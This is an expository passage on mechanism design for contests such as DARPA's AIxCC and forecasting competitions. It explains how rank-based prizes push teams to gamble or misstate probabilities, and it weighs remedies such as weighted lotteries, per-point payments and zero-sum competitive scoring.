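Break-even probabilities and proper scoring rules both assume that a team wants the highest expected score. AIxCC paid its top three teams $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, so an extra point was worth money only if it changed a team's place. Trail of Bits finished second, 8.7 points ahead of Theori in third, and won $1.5 million more.

Suppose a team has 95 points near the end of a contest, its only rival has 100, and only the winner gets a prize. The team has one doubtful finding left, with a 20% chance of gaining 10 points and an 80% chance of losing 5. Submitting it lowers the team's score by 2 points on average, and the usual rule would require a 33% chance of success. But the team will lose if it does nothing, and it has a 20% chance of winning if it submits. A higher penalty wouldn't deter it, because it gets no prize whether it finishes on 95 or 45.

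The leader has the opposite incentive. Suppose it has a finding with a 60% chance of gaining 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 10. Submitting it would add 2 points on average, but would carry a 40% chance of dropping the leader to 90, behind the rival on 95. The leader should therefore withhold the finding, even though it is probably real. Awarding a prize only for first place can thus produce both errors in the same contest, with one team submitting a guess while the other withholds a finding.

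Prizes for lower places reduce the temptation to gamble. With a third team on 92 and the prizes used in AIxCC, the team on 95 is sure of $3 million if it does nothing. If it gambles, it has a 20% chance of $4 million and an 80% chance of falling to third place and winning $1.5 million, an average of $2 million.

The systems ran unattended in the AIxCC final, so each team had to choose its policy beforehand. A team that expected to be outclassed had the most reason to choose a risky one. Some finalists sent unproved patches, but these could have been worth sending for their expected points alone, so they aren't evidence that teams took risks for this reason.

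Rank prizes also distort stated probabilities. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about beating one another as well as about their scores, and found that they should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. A system might then report 5% for a finding it had estimated at 30%, and a maintainer who reads only findings rated 9% or higher would never see it.

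Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, another believes it has a 90% chance, and the one with the better Brier score wins. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she states 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

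Andrew Landgraf did this sort of calculation when he won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. He modelled the games and his rivals' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

A maintainer could try to undo the exaggeration. Lichtendahl and Winkler show how a decision maker can revise the probabilities that competitive forecasters report, but the maintainer would need a good idea of how each team had distorted its numbers.

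### A lottery, and what it costs

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. A forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities, but such a contest has only finitely many possible results, so some different statements must lead to the same result.

Their remedy is to pick the winner by a weighted lottery. With *n* forecasters, and scores *R* equal to 1 minus the Brier penalty, forecaster *i* wins with probability

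$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\left(R_i-\text{average score of the others}\right)$$

Under the lottery, her chance of winning rises in proportion to her own score, and a proper rule makes that score highest, on average, when she states her true belief. The table shows the lottery for the forecaster who believes the probability is 80% when her rival states 90%.

| What she states | Her chance of winning if the best score wins | Her chance in the lottery |
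|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |

The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses, and few organisers would want to award $4 million that way. No forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, which is 29% for seven finalists. If one finalist averaged a score of 0.9 and the other six averaged 0.8, the best would win 15.7% of the time, hardly more than the 14.3% it would get from a random draw.

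A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%, but this can take many events. If two teams' average scores differ by 0.1, the better team would win about 64% of the time with 13 events (the number of SARIF alerts in the AIxCC final), 79% with 63 events and 99.9% with 1,000.

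This version also requires independent events, so that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the others. The five overflows planted in shadowsocks-libev were the same mistake repeated, so they wouldn't qualify. The lotteries also assume that everyone forecasts the same events. That holds for SARIF alerts, which went to every team, but not for a search in which each system lists its own suspected flaws.

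An organiser could avoid the lottery by paying a fixed amount per point. At $7,000 a point, the AIxCC finalists would have received about $8.6 million in total, close to what DARPA paid the top three, and the gap between second and third place would have been worth $61,000. But the organiser wouldn't know the total bill in advance, and Witkowski and colleagues note that a single large prize attracts more publicity and requires fewer payments.

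Dividing a fixed prize pool in proportion to the scores would cap the total payout but distort the forecasts again, because each forecaster's share would depend on a total that varies with the outcome. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), Kilgour and Gerchak avoid this by paying each forecaster the difference between her score and the average of the others' scores. The payments sum to zero and forecasters still do best by reporting their true probabilities, but those who score below average have to pay the rest unless the organiser adds a subsidy.
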